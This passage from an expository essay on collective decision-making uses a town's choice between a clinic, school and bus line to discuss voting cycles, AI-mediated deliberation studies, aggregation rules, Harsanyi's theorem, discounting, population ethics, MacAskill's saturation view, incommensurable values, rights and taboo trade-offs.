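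| Neither is true | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the premises makes the council more likely to build a worthwhile bus line, and voting on the conclusion makes it more likely to avoid a bad one. The council can choose between the procedures by deciding whether it would be worse to build a bad line or to miss a worthwhile one.

### Whether discussion helps

Discussion can give people better information, though it can also spread one person's mistake to everybody. Some political theorists hope that it will also prevent cycles. For that, it is enough that people come to see the options as lying along the same line, for instance from cheap and dirty sources of electricity to clean and expensive ones, even if they still disagree about which is best.

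*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with data from nine Deliberative Polls. In these events, a random sample of the public receives balanced briefing material and spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Across the polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues, before and after deliberating. The study measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common line. In the town example this share is two thirds, because any two of the three groups fit on one line but the third does not. This is the lowest share possible with three options and no ties.

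The share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by about 14 points on seven issues that had received little public attention and by 12 points on three that had received a moderate amount. It did not rise on the three most prominent issues, such as the future of the British monarchy. The rise was 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 points among those who knew less, which suggests that participants were not just copying their leaders. Agreement about the best option fell on nine of the 13 issues, so participants did not generally converge on a favourite.

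The evidence is fairly narrow, since nine of the issues concerned electricity in Texas. Both before and after discussion, every issue had an option that no majority ranked below any other, so there was no cycle at the top for discussion to remove. The winning option changed on eight issues, so discussion affected which option won more than whether there was a winner. Agreeing on a single line can also have a drawback. If the town came to treat the choice as a question of price, residents who cared about loneliness would struggle to get that concern considered.

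An AI mediator can also help a group by drafting new options. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes one that was tested on British participants, usually in groups of five. Members wrote down their opinions privately. One language model drafted possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner from those predicted rankings. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Arrow's theorem still applies to the voting rule, but a well-drafted statement may attract support that none of the original opinions had.

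Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were trained participants, not professionals, and could not revise their statements after criticism. In the main experiments, groups moved towards one side of an issue, widening the gap between the shares of members on each side by about eight percentage points. The gap did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average. Their views had 29 percent of the weight in first drafts and 36 percent in revised ones. Only 200 of the 5,734 participants formed a representative sample, but Tessler and colleagues found similar results among them.

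Later work bears on this early result only indirectly. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), several language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions, so the fair treatment of minorities in small groups may not carry over to large ones. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI would facilitate it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In a randomised experiment with 391 groups, discussions were 0.31 standard deviations higher in quality when a chatbot had first helped participants reflect on their own views. None of these studies shows that groups make better decisions with an AI mediator.

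### Whether the people have a will

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker drew on Arrow's theorem to argue that if the result of a vote depends on the voting rule and on whoever sets the agenda, it cannot express the will of the people. He concluded that the phrase "the will of the people" has no clear meaning. Riker still valued elections because voters can use them to remove officials.

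The voting rule can change the outcome even without a cycle. Suppose 400 residents rank the clinic first, the school second and the bus line third. Another 300 rank them in the opposite order, and 200 rank the school first, the bus line second and the clinic third. The clinic wins if each resident votes only for a favourite. If the top two go to a second round, the bus line beats the clinic by 500 to 400. If residents vote on each pair of options, the school wins, because a majority prefers it to either alternative. The different results therefore don't show that the residents lack a collective preference. The school loses under the first two rules because they ignore how many people rank it second.

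Riker's case is therefore strongest where there is a cycle. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie replies that cycles are rare in practice. List and colleagues cite several other researchers who agree, but note that this is not generally accepted. If three voters each picked one of the six strict rankings of three options at random, a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6 percent. The figure rises to about 9 percent for very large groups. People's rankings are not random, and shared ways of seeing an issue usually make cycles less likely. However, most elections don't record full rankings, so a cycle could go unnoticed.

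How common cycles are also depends on what people vote on. When three groups divide $900,000 and each wants as much as possible for itself, every division loses to some other division in a majority vote. If each group gets $300,000, A and B can vote to take $450,000 each. C can then offer B $500,000 and keep $400,000, and A can respond with another offer. A town that votes on how to share out its budget may face this problem, even if cycles are rare in elections for mayor.

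Riker's conclusion is too strong, since the residents do have a collective preference when one option beats every other. On some questions they may still have no collective preference, and then the town has to justify its procedure without claiming that the result is what the people wanted. Even a clear majority preference may not show what is best for the group, because vote counts don't measure how much each resident stands to gain or lose.

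## Weighing gains to some people against losses to others

Suppose the council had trustworthy figures for how well each resident's life would go under each project. The table shows these welfare levels for a typical resident of each group. These levels replace the gains in the opening example but keep the same rankings.

| Project | A | B | C | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
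| Clinic | 16 | 1 | 4 | 21 | 7.00 | 1 |
| School | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 7.41 | 2 |
| Bus line | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 6.24 | 4 |

Three well-known rules each rank a different project first. In the formulas, w₁ to wₙ are the welfare levels of the n people in the group, and W is the group's score under the rule.

- The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's welfare: W = w₁ + … + wₙ. It picks the clinic.
- Prioritarian rules give extra weight to gains for the badly off: W = g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ), where g rises with welfare, but more and more slowly. If g is the square root, the school wins.
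- Under the maximin rule, only the worst-off person's level counts: W = min(w₁, …, wₙ). It picks the bus line.

The utilitarian rule selects the clinic even though it leaves B at 1, because a sum ignores distribution (Card and Smith, *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, 2020). Maximin counts only the worst-off person's welfare, so it ranks the bus line above even a project that would put A and B at 1,000 and C at 3.9. Prioritarians avoid both results, but they have to decide how much priority to give the badly off. With the square root, a small gain counts four times as much for someone at 1 as for someone at 16. If g raised welfare to the power of 0.9 instead, the clinic would win.

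Egalitarians also favour the badly off, but they do so because they think inequality is bad in itself. Prioritarians care more about C's gains because C is badly off, whether or not anyone else is better off. Derek Parfit used the levelling-down objection to show the difference. Suppose the town builds the school, and a disaster then lowers A and B from 9 to 2, where C already is. Nobody gains and 600 people lose, but the inequality is gone. An egalitarian has to say that the town is now better in one respect, while a prioritarian can deny that it is better in any respect.

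Egalitarians can answer that the disaster still makes the town worse overall. If an egalitarian subtracts the gap between the best off and the worst off from the total, the town scores 13 before the disaster and 6 after it. But if she subtracts three times the gap, the scores are −1 and 6, and she would have to conclude that the disaster made the town better overall. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that an outcome can be better in one respect without being better for anyone. He thinks, for example, that it is bad if the wicked fare better than the good, even if this is bad for nobody.

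### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

If the council measured B's welfare in units half as large, B's figures would double to 2, 18 and 8. Each person would still rank the options the same way, but the totals would be 22 for the clinic, 29 for the school and 17 for the bus line, so the utilitarian rule would pick the school. Multiplying B's figures in the table by any number above 1.125 would also make the rule pick the school.

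The three rules require different interpersonal comparisons. The utilitarian rule requires the council to compare the sizes of people's gains and losses but not their levels of welfare, since adding 100 to B's figure for every project would not change which project it picks. Maximin requires the council to know only who is worse off than whom. The square-root rule requires both kinds of comparison and a meaningful zero. If the council added 100 to all nine figures, the square-root rule would pick the clinic, because A, B and C would then get almost equal weight.

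Many economists have doubted that one person's gain can be compared with another's loss. Levy and Peart's *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (2016) opens with a passage by the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, and that nobody could ever tell if the difference were in the same proportion for everything. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins raised this kind of doubt about an argument for taxing the rich. Economists led by Arthur Pigou had reasoned that an extra dollar does less for people the more money they have, so moving money from rich to poor raises total welfare. As the Mises Institute's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts, Robbins replied that this argument relies on comparing satisfaction between people. An extra dollar may do less for a rich man than it did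 when he was poor, but it doesn't follow that it does less for him than for somebody else. Robbins did not object to treating people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he thought this was an ethical assumption and not a scientific finding.

*10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) criticises Robbins's doubts as a kind of solipsism, the view that we can know only our own minds. People judge from behaviour, circumstances and shared biology that someone with a severe burn is suffering more than someone with an itch. Economists who refuse to make such judgements have no obvious reason to believe that other people feel anything at all. This argument is convincing for large differences, but less helpful for deciding whether B's units should count for 1.1 or 1.2 times as much as A's.

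Another approach is to look for a common unit of welfare. Some hedonists use the smallest change in pleasure that a person can notice, and assume that each such change is worth the same to everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that people who notice finer differences would then gain more welfare from the same improvement in their circumstances. These people may in fact gain more, or they may just be better at noticing differences in pleasure without enjoying things more.

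Rough comparisons between people are sometimes enough, as Amartya Sen suggested. The school has a higher total than the bus line unless C's units count for more than three and a third times as much as A's and B's. Someone who doesn't know the exact ratio but is confident it is lower than that can rule out the bus line on utilitarian grounds, though she still cannot choose between the clinic and the school.

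### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Classical utilitarians gave little argument for adding up welfare instead of combining it in some other way. Harsanyi (1955) offered an argument based on risk in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. One version of the theorem, which uses what is good for people instead of what they prefer, has three premises.

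- Individual rationality: for each person, we can assign a number called utility to every outcome, so that one prospect is better for her than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Expected utility is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- Overall rationality: the same is true of how good prospects are for the group.
- Ex ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

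It follows that, with suitable scales for individual utilities, one prospect is better for the group than another exactly when the sum of everyone's expected utilities is higher. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why using an example with two people, Ann and Bob. Each person's utility scale runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The group's scale runs from 0, where both get their worst outcome, to 1, where both get their best. The aim is to find x, the group's utility when Ann gets something with a utility of a for her and Bob gets something with a utility of b for him.

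1. Let v be the group's utility when Ann gets her best outcome and Bob his worst. If Bob gets his worst outcome whatever happens, ex ante Pareto makes the group's ranking follow Ann's. Her getting a is as good for her as a probability a of her best outcome and otherwise her worst, so it has a group utility of a × v.
2. In the same way, if u is the group's utility when Bob gets his best outcome and Ann her worst, Bob's getting b while Ann gets her worst has a group utility of b × u.
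3. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, either both get their things or both get their worst outcomes. In the other, either Ann gets hers and Bob his worst, or Bob gets his and Ann her worst. Each person has the same chances in both, so by ex ante Pareto the two are equally good.
4. The group's expected utility is x/2 for the toss in which they share the same luck and (a × v + b × u)/2 for the other. So x = a × v + b × u, which is a weighted sum of their utilities.

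For example, if a is 0.8, b is 0.4 and both weights are 0.5, then x is 0.6. The theorem does not determine the weights. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle requires that we can compare different people's levels of well-being, so the theorem does not by itself resolve Robbins's objection to such comparisons.

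Egalitarians can object to the comparison of the two coin tosses. When Ann and Bob share their luck, they both get something or both do badly, whereas in the other toss one of them always ends up worse off than the other. Anyone who thinks unequal outcomes are bad in themselves has a reason to prefer the toss with shared luck, and so to reject ex ante Pareto.

The economist Peter Diamond attacked overall rationality in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper. Suppose Ann and Bob need the same treatment equally, and there is enough for only one of them. Expected utility theory implies that if treating Ann and treating Bob are equally good, tossing a coin between them is just as good as giving the treatment to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, answers by including the procedure in the description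 of the outcome. "Ann is treated after a fair draw" is then a different outcome from "Ann is treated because the council picked her", and the first can be better without contradicting the theory. This answer keeps the premise but weakens it, since redescribing outcomes could explain away other apparent violations too.

Harsanyi's utilities come from the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, so Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that they may reflect attitudes to risk as well as well-being. Suppose a resident's utility is the square root of her welfare. A coin toss between 16 and 4 is then as good for her as 9 for certain, although the average of the gamble is 10. Adding up these utilities gives the column of square roots in the table, so on Harsanyi's own premises the town should build the school. The theorem links how a group should treat inequality to how people should treat risk. If it is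 rational for people to be cautious with their own welfare, the group should give priority to the badly off. It should add up welfare only if people should be neutral about risk.

To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs people to be neutral about risk to their own well-being. Staking all your well-being on a double-or-nothing coin toss would then be no worse for you than keeping what you have, which few people believe. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves offers a different defence, arguing that before decision theory, talk of "how much" better off someone is did not refer to any one quantity, just as calling a box "twice as big" could mean it is twice as tall or has twice the volume. On this view, Harsanyi was free to define amounts of well-being by utilities. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes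 that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but does not think this feature rescues Harsanyi's argument.

Greaves's defence works only if there is no better way to measure amounts of well-being. One alternative is to ask whether moving from the bus line to the school would be a bigger improvement for someone than moving from the school to the clinic. If people can make such judgements reliably, they have a measure that involves no gambles, and Sen's objection stands.

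Harsanyi also asked what a rational person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone. In the town, her average welfare would be 7 with the clinic, 6.67 with the school and 4.33 with the bus line, so she would choose the clinic if she were neutral about risk. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but argued that people who knew nothing about their place in society should not assign probabilities and should protect themselves against the worst result. A person who chose the bus line for that reason would accept a much lower average to avoid a one-in-three chance of ending up at 1 instead of 4.

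### Whether the numbers should count

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it, and five others need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin, giving everyone an equal chance of survival. He argues that nobody suffers five deaths, since each of the six people stands to lose only their own life.

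Taurek's critics reply that his view gives no weight to additional people. If one life is at stake on each side, a coin toss seems right. If a second person joins one side and the decision procedure stays the same, her life has made no difference to the decision. Taurek also has to say that saving the one and saving the five are not equally good, even though neither is better. If they were equally good, saving the one would presumably also be as good as saving only four of the five. Saving all five would then be exactly as good as saving four of them, which is false by the Pareto principle.

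The worry behind his view extends beyond the drug case. Rawls complained that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Someone who endures a painful operation to be healthier later receives the benefit, but if the town harms B to benefit A, nobody experiences the net gain. Even Jeremy Bentham, who made utilitarianism famous, had doubts about adding up different people's happiness. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his remark that one might as well add 20 apples to 20 pears.

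A utilitarian can reply that any rule for a town of 900 must favour some residents over others, and that giving each person's welfare the same weight is a way to respect them all. A critic then needs another rule, such as choosing the project that minimises the largest loss to any one person, compared with that person's best option. The largest loss is 8 units with the clinic, for a resident of B, 7 with the school and 12 with the bus line, so by this rule the town should build the school. The rule ignores how many people bear each loss, so the result would be the same if A had 3,000 members and B had three.

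Adding up welfare can give answers that most people reject when many people gain a little and one person loses a lot. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Thomas Scanlon describes Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. If Jones loses 100 units by waiting and each viewer gains 0.001 from an uninterrupted match, the gains to more than 100,000 viewers outweigh his loss. Most people think he should be freed no matter how many are watching. But they also think it would be better to save a large number of people from paralysis than one person from death, so they do not reject all adding up.

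Supporters of partial aggregation accept both judgements. They allow many smaller losses to outweigh a larger one only if each smaller loss is serious enough in comparison. Suppose one loss counts against another only if it is at least half as large. Preventing three losses of 50 units is then better than preventing one loss of 100, and preventing seven losses of 25 is better than preventing three of 50. At the seventh such step, preventing 255 losses of about 0.8 units is better than preventing 127 losses twice that size. Yet a loss of 0.8 is too small to count against a loss of 100, so preventing the loss of 100 is better than preventing the 255 small ones. The ranking goes in a circle, as majority votes can. Raising or lowering the threshold only changes the number of steps.

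Some defenders accept this and say that partial aggregation is a theory of what to do, not of which outcome is better, and that the right choice may depend on which options are available. Risk creates another problem for them. Suppose a million people have headaches, and each could take a pill that would cure the headache but carry a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each person might reasonably take it, since people run similar risks for small conveniences. If they all do, about one will die and the rest will be cured. Someone who thinks no number of headaches can outweigh a death must either forbid a pill that everyone has good reason to want, or explain why the death matters less when nobody knows in advance who will die.

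### Counting people who live later

Some of the people affected by a decision live much later than others. The school might stand for a century, while the town pays for it now. Economists usually compare benefits at different dates by discounting, which reduces the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 1 percent, $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today. At 5 percent, it is worth about $7,600. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether a long-lived project looks worthwhile.

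The standard guide to the rate is a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for money, g is how fast consumption per person grows each year, and η is how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. The remaining term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare itself is discounted just because it comes later.

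If δ is 0, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 2 percent. A later dollar is then worth less only because later people will be richer, not because their welfare matters less. If consumption were shrinking, a later dollar would, by the same reasoning, be worth more than a present one. Pure time preference is harder to justify. With a δ of 1 percent, a death in 100 years counts for about 37 percent of a death today, and a death in 500 years for less than 1 percent. Ramsey thought such discounting ethically indefensible. A small δ can allow for the risk that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits. Some economists defend a larger δ because, without it, the present generation might have to save an enormous share of its income for the many people who come later.

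In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed about 200 experts on this question. The median recommended rate was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters found that figure acceptable. At that rate, $1 million in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today. The most common answer for δ was zero and the median was 0.5 percent. Most respondents did not simply apply Ramsey's formula, so even those who agreed on 2 percent disagreed about the reasons for it. A survey the same team published in 2023 found that philosophers and economists support similar climate policies, but for different reasons. Governments have not settled on a rate. The United States adopted 2 percent for most regulatory analysis in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the older rates of 3 and 7 percent. At 7 percent, $1 million in 100 years is worth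 about $1,150 today.

According to The Philosopher, William MacAskill allows that later people's claims might count for somewhat less, but thinks this hardly matters because there may be so many of them. This is right if each later person counts for a fixed fraction of a present one, such as a tenth. But it is wrong if the weight of people's claims shrinks by a constant percentage each year, because at 1 percent a year and with a stable population, the whole future counts for only about as much as the next 100 years would without discounting.

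### When the choice changes who exists

A town that improves its schools may attract young families and have more births. Utilitarians agree that welfare should be added up when the population is fixed, as *Population Ethics* notes, but they disagree about whether creating more people with good lives makes the world better.

If it does, Bradley's objection to totals applies, since a million people at 0.1 have a higher total than 900 people at 100. This is an example of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

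Judging outcomes by average welfare avoids the repugnant conclusion but has unacceptable results of its own. Suppose 900 people each have a welfare of 10. Adding ten people at −5, whose lives are worse than no life at all, lowers the average to about 9.8, while adding 900 people at 8 lowers it to 9. By this standard, it is better to create ten miserable people than 900 happy ones. And if everyone is at −10, adding people at −5 counts as an improvement because it raises the average.

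The repugnant conclusion also follows from judgements that don't rely on total welfare alone. Suppose 900 people each have a welfare of 100. If they all rise to 101 and a million people are added at 1, with lives worth living, the outcome seems no worse, since everyone who already existed is better off. Moving all 1,000,900 people to 1.2 then seems better, because the total and the average are both higher and everyone is equal. If both judgements are right, a million barely good lives are better than 900 excellent ones. A critical-level view blocks the argument by counting a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some positive level, such as 5. But it also counts a new life at 3 as making things worse, even though that life is good for the person who lives it.

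### Saturationism

MacAskill, working with Christian Tarsney, proposes another solution in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He starts from a different objection to existing theories. If everyone in a large population of people with very good but very different lives were replaced by an exact copy of whoever is best off, total and average welfare would rise and inequality would disappear. Most theories therefore rank the copies higher. If minds could be run on computers, these theories would imply that we should fill the future with copies of whichever mind produces the most welfare from given resources. MacAskill thinks the varied population is better, and concludes that variety has value of its own.

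On his view, possible experiences form a landscape in which similar kinds lie close together. A good experience adds "intensity" to its own place and to nearby places. The value at each place rises with intensity and never reaches a fixed maximum, but it rises more and more slowly, so each additional near-copy of an experience adds less value. The value of a world is the sum of these values over all places, minus a matching sum for bad experiences.

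MacAskill illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The outer eight cells represent kinds of experience with substantial welfare, and the middle cell represents barely good ones. A substantial experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, while a barely good one affects only the middle cell. A cell with x units of welfare has a value of x/(x + 1). Suppose a world has 6 units of welfare of the kind in the middle of the top row. Six cells get 1 unit each, so each has a value of 1/2 and the world has a value of 3. Adding 6 more units of the same kind would raise the world's value to 4, while adding 6 units of the kind in the middle of the bottom row would raise it to 5.

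Barely good experiences alone can never give this toy world a value of 1, however many there are, because they affect only one cell. A world with all the other kinds can approach 9. This blocks the argument from 900 excellent lives to a million barely good ones. The final step replaced everyone's experiences with barely good ones, and MacAskill denies that greater equality and a higher average make up for the lost variety. He therefore has to give up the unrestricted Pareto principle, since in his view a change that benefits everyone can make the world worse if it makes their experiences more alike. He keeps the principle for cases where the kinds of experience stay the same.

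The most questionable assumption is that barely good experiences cover only a small part of the landscape. MacAskill argues that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, cannot be barely good. But he says we may shape the landscape to fit our moral judgements, including our dislike of the repugnant conclusion. An argument that relies on this provides no independent reason to reject that conclusion. The assumption also doesn't rule out a huge population whose lives contain great joys and almost equally great suffering. MacAskill accepts that such a population could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, and does not find this repugnant.

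MacAskill considers suffering the strongest objection to his view. If the toy world contained only 6,000 units of suffering of the kind in the middle of the top row, each of the six affected cells would already be close to its limit, so another 6,000 units would lower the world's value by only about 0.003. A single pleasant experience worth 0.005 units would more than make up for that. He could remove the limit for suffering, but then a tiny chance of preventing enough suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia. He replies that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has similar results, and that in a realistic version these results would arise only with astronomical numbers of near-copies.

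Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that MacAskill misunderstands why variety matters. It argues that people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways, so no theorist can map valuable experiences in advance. This is a good reason to distrust any particular map, but it does not show that variety lacks value of its own. The Institute also needs some way of comparing futures, since it accepts that some are much better than others. Saturationism would make almost no difference to the town's choice of a project, because with so few people it gives nearly the same results as adding up welfare.

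## Values that resist a common scale

The rules for weighing gains against losses all start from one welfare figure per person. Producing that figure means putting health, liberty, beauty and loyalty on a single scale, which may be impossible even when only one person is choosing and nobody disagrees with her. Irene owns a disused watermill and wants to leave it to the town. If she restores it, the town will have a beautiful building and she will keep a promise to her father. If she turns it into a swimming pool, the residents will be healthier. She may be unable to say which is better.

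Three claims about cases like this are easy to confuse.

- Value pluralism is the claim that there are several basic values, which do not all derive from one. Isaiah Berlin defended it in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958). He thought that a society that gives up some liberty for the sake of equality really loses something, even if it is right to do so.
- Some values may have no common unit, so that nobody can say how much of one is worth a given amount of another.
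- Some options may be incomparable, which means that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers use "incommensurable" for the lack of a common unit and others for the lack of any ranking, which can cause confusion. Options without a common unit can still be ranked. Saving a child's life is better than repainting the mill, though nobody could say how many times better. Someone who believes there are several basic values can consistently accept a fixed exchange rate between two of them, such as beauty and health. Even with only one basic value, such as pleasure, some options might be incomparable if pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, as John Stuart Mill believed.

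### The small-improvement argument

If neither the mill nor the pool is better, they might be equally good. The small-improvement argument is meant to rule this out. A well-known version by the philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is about a choice between two careers. In Irene's case, the argument goes as follows.

1. The mill is neither better nor worse than the pool.
2. A pool with slightly warmer changing rooms is better than the original pool.
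3. The pool with warmer changing rooms is still not better than the mill.
4. If the mill and the original pool were equally good, anything better than the pool would also be better than the mill. The pool with warmer changing rooms would then be better than the mill, which contradicts step 3.

The mill and the pool are therefore not equally good. If Irene were choosing between two equally good pool designs, adding warmer changing rooms to one would make it the better choice.

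A sceptic can reply that either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, and Irene just doesn't know enough to tell which. Raz accepted the argument's conclusion. He held that the options are incomparable, and that Irene may choose either because she has good reasons for both.

Ruth Chang believes that two comparable options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She argues for this by comparing Mozart's creativity with that of a series of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one. Irene could likewise imagine a series of pools, each slightly worse than the one before, ending with a cold and leaking pool that is clearly worse than the mill. Chang finds it implausible that one small change could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If she is right, the mill is comparable with every pool in the series, including the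 first. Critics object that arguments by small steps are unreliable, because removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough of them does.

John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help, because the word "bald" has no exact boundary. If "better" is vague in the same way, it may be neither true nor false that the mill is better. Broome also argues that if "better" is vague, no two options are incomparable, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle he relies on.

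Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is compatible with vagueness. She replies that people can settle borderline cases by stipulation. Once a club decided who counts as bald for its purposes, there would be nothing left to find out. But if Irene stipulated that the mill counts as better, she could still wonder whether it is.

Which explanation is correct matters in practice because it determines whether more information would help. If Irene is merely ignorant, a survey of likely swimmers might reveal the better option. If the options are incomparable, on a par or a borderline case, she could learn every relevant fact and still have to choose without finding that either is better. *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a draft paper by Chang (2025), applies parity to the design of AI systems that would involve people in such choices.

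### How reasonable choices can leave a town worse off

On one common view, a choice is justified as long as no available option is better. Either of two incomparable options is then permissible, but a series of such choices can do harm. Suppose Irene leaves the decision to the council, which first plans to restore the mill and give it a garden. A year later it switches to the pool, which is no worse. By the following year, architects' fees have used up some of the money, and the council switches to restoring the mill without a garden. This may also be permissible, because losing the garden is too small a change to make the mill worse than the pool. But the town now has a plan that is plainly worse than its first one. If the council then pays to add the garden back, it returns to its original plan but has less money. Unlike the majority cycles described earlier, which need voters who disagree,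 this can happen even if every councillor agrees at every step.

One remedy relies on the reasons for choosing the projects. The town gains little from an unfinished mill or pool, so the reasons for building either are also reasons against changing plans every year. Residents may also grow attached to the plan they have. This remedy helps with long projects but less with choices that take effect at once, such as which of two paintings to hang in the town hall.

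Broome's remedy is to say that when the council chose the pool over a mill with a garden, it also chose the pool over any worse version of the mill. It may change its mind only by disowning that decision. A newly elected council could do this sincerely, and the town would still end up with a worse mill than it could have had. Broome accepts this result because he doesn't think it is always irrational to end up worse off than one could have been. Chang suggests that when options are on a par, people can create a new reason to stick with one by committing to it.

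A council that mainly wants to avoid the loss can follow a simpler rule and never adopt a plan that is worse than one it has turned down. It would then reject the mill without a garden, and would not need to decide whether the mill or the pool is better. The rule needs an exception for changed circumstances. If the pool became impossible to build and the garden land had been sold, the plain mill might be the best option left.

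Incomparability also complicates choices under risk. Suppose two builders will act on the same coin toss. The first will build the mill on heads or the pool on tails, and add a bench either way. The second will build the pool on heads or the mill on tails, with no bench. However the coin lands, the first builder's result is not better than the second's, because a bench is too small an improvement to make either building better than the other. But the first builder offers the same chance of each building as the second, plus a bench. Caspar Hare, who introduced this problem in 2010, thinks we should choose the first builder.

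### Rights and thresholds

People who respect a right often refuse to weigh it against other things. Robert Nozick called such rights side constraints, because they limit what people may do in pursuit of their goals and are not goals themselves. Suppose a blackmailer is about to steal the private letters of five residents, and the police can stop him only by secretly reading the letters of a sixth, who is innocent. The police should read her letters if privacy is a goal, since one violation is better than five, but not if it is a constraint.

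Critics find it paradoxical to condemn violations of privacy but forbid one that would prevent more of them. Defenders answer that the sixth resident has a right to have the police leave her letters alone, and that other people's need for protection does not entitle the police to use them. This answer will not convince someone who judges only by outcomes.

A constraint is different from a value that trumps others. If health trumped beauty, even the smallest gain in health would be worth more than any amount of beauty. The two values would then be easy to compare, and the town could not spend anything on beauty while money could still prevent one more cold. A constraint on reading people's letters doesn't use up the budget, because the police can respect it by doing nothing. A right to medical care does cost money, so the town has to weigh it against other spending.

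An absolute constraint would forbid the police to read the letters even to stop someone from poisoning the whole town. Many defenders of constraints therefore accept a threshold at which the constraint no longer applies. Any exact threshold looks arbitrary. If it is 100 lives, the police may read the letters to save 100 people but not to save 99. Larry Alexander pointed out in 2000 that rescuers who were one life short of the threshold would have a reason to put another person in danger, so that they could save everybody. A vague threshold avoids an exact number, but the police still have to decide what to do in borderline cases.

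Uncertainty about the facts creates a similar problem, as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006. A court that could not take any risk of punishing an innocent person could never punish anyone. Suppose instead that it may convict whenever the chance of innocence is below 5 percent, so it may convict a defendant who has a 1 percent chance of being innocent. If it convicts 100 such defendants, and the chances are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is innocent. Together, these permissible convictions carry far more risk than the court is supposed to take. Anyone who sets the acceptable risk also has to consider how many guilty people would go free, and so still has to weigh one harm against the other.

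### Taboo trade-offs

Refusing to weigh something can also be part of valuing it. Raz says most people would be indignant if they were offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks someone willing to trade such companionship for money is incapable of having it. But he doesn't think the indignation shows that companionship is worth more than money, since people who prefer money need not be irrational. Chang objects that Raz's account seems to make incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

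Fiske and Tetlock observed in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it offensive even to be asked how much money their children or friendships are worth. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested such reactions in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They call a trade-off taboo if it sets money against a sacred value such as life, and tragic if it sets one sacred value against another.

For their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. They rated their anger, their opinion of anyone who would allow the deal, and whether the law should ban it. These ratings, combined into a moral outrage score from 1 to 7, averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the ordinary ones, though the 12 libertarians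 were hardly bothered by either. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to campaign against the sale of adoption rights if they had just read about the taboo deals.

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save five-year-old Johnny or on other things, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two equally sick boys. The researchers also varied which option he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. The table shows the average outrage.

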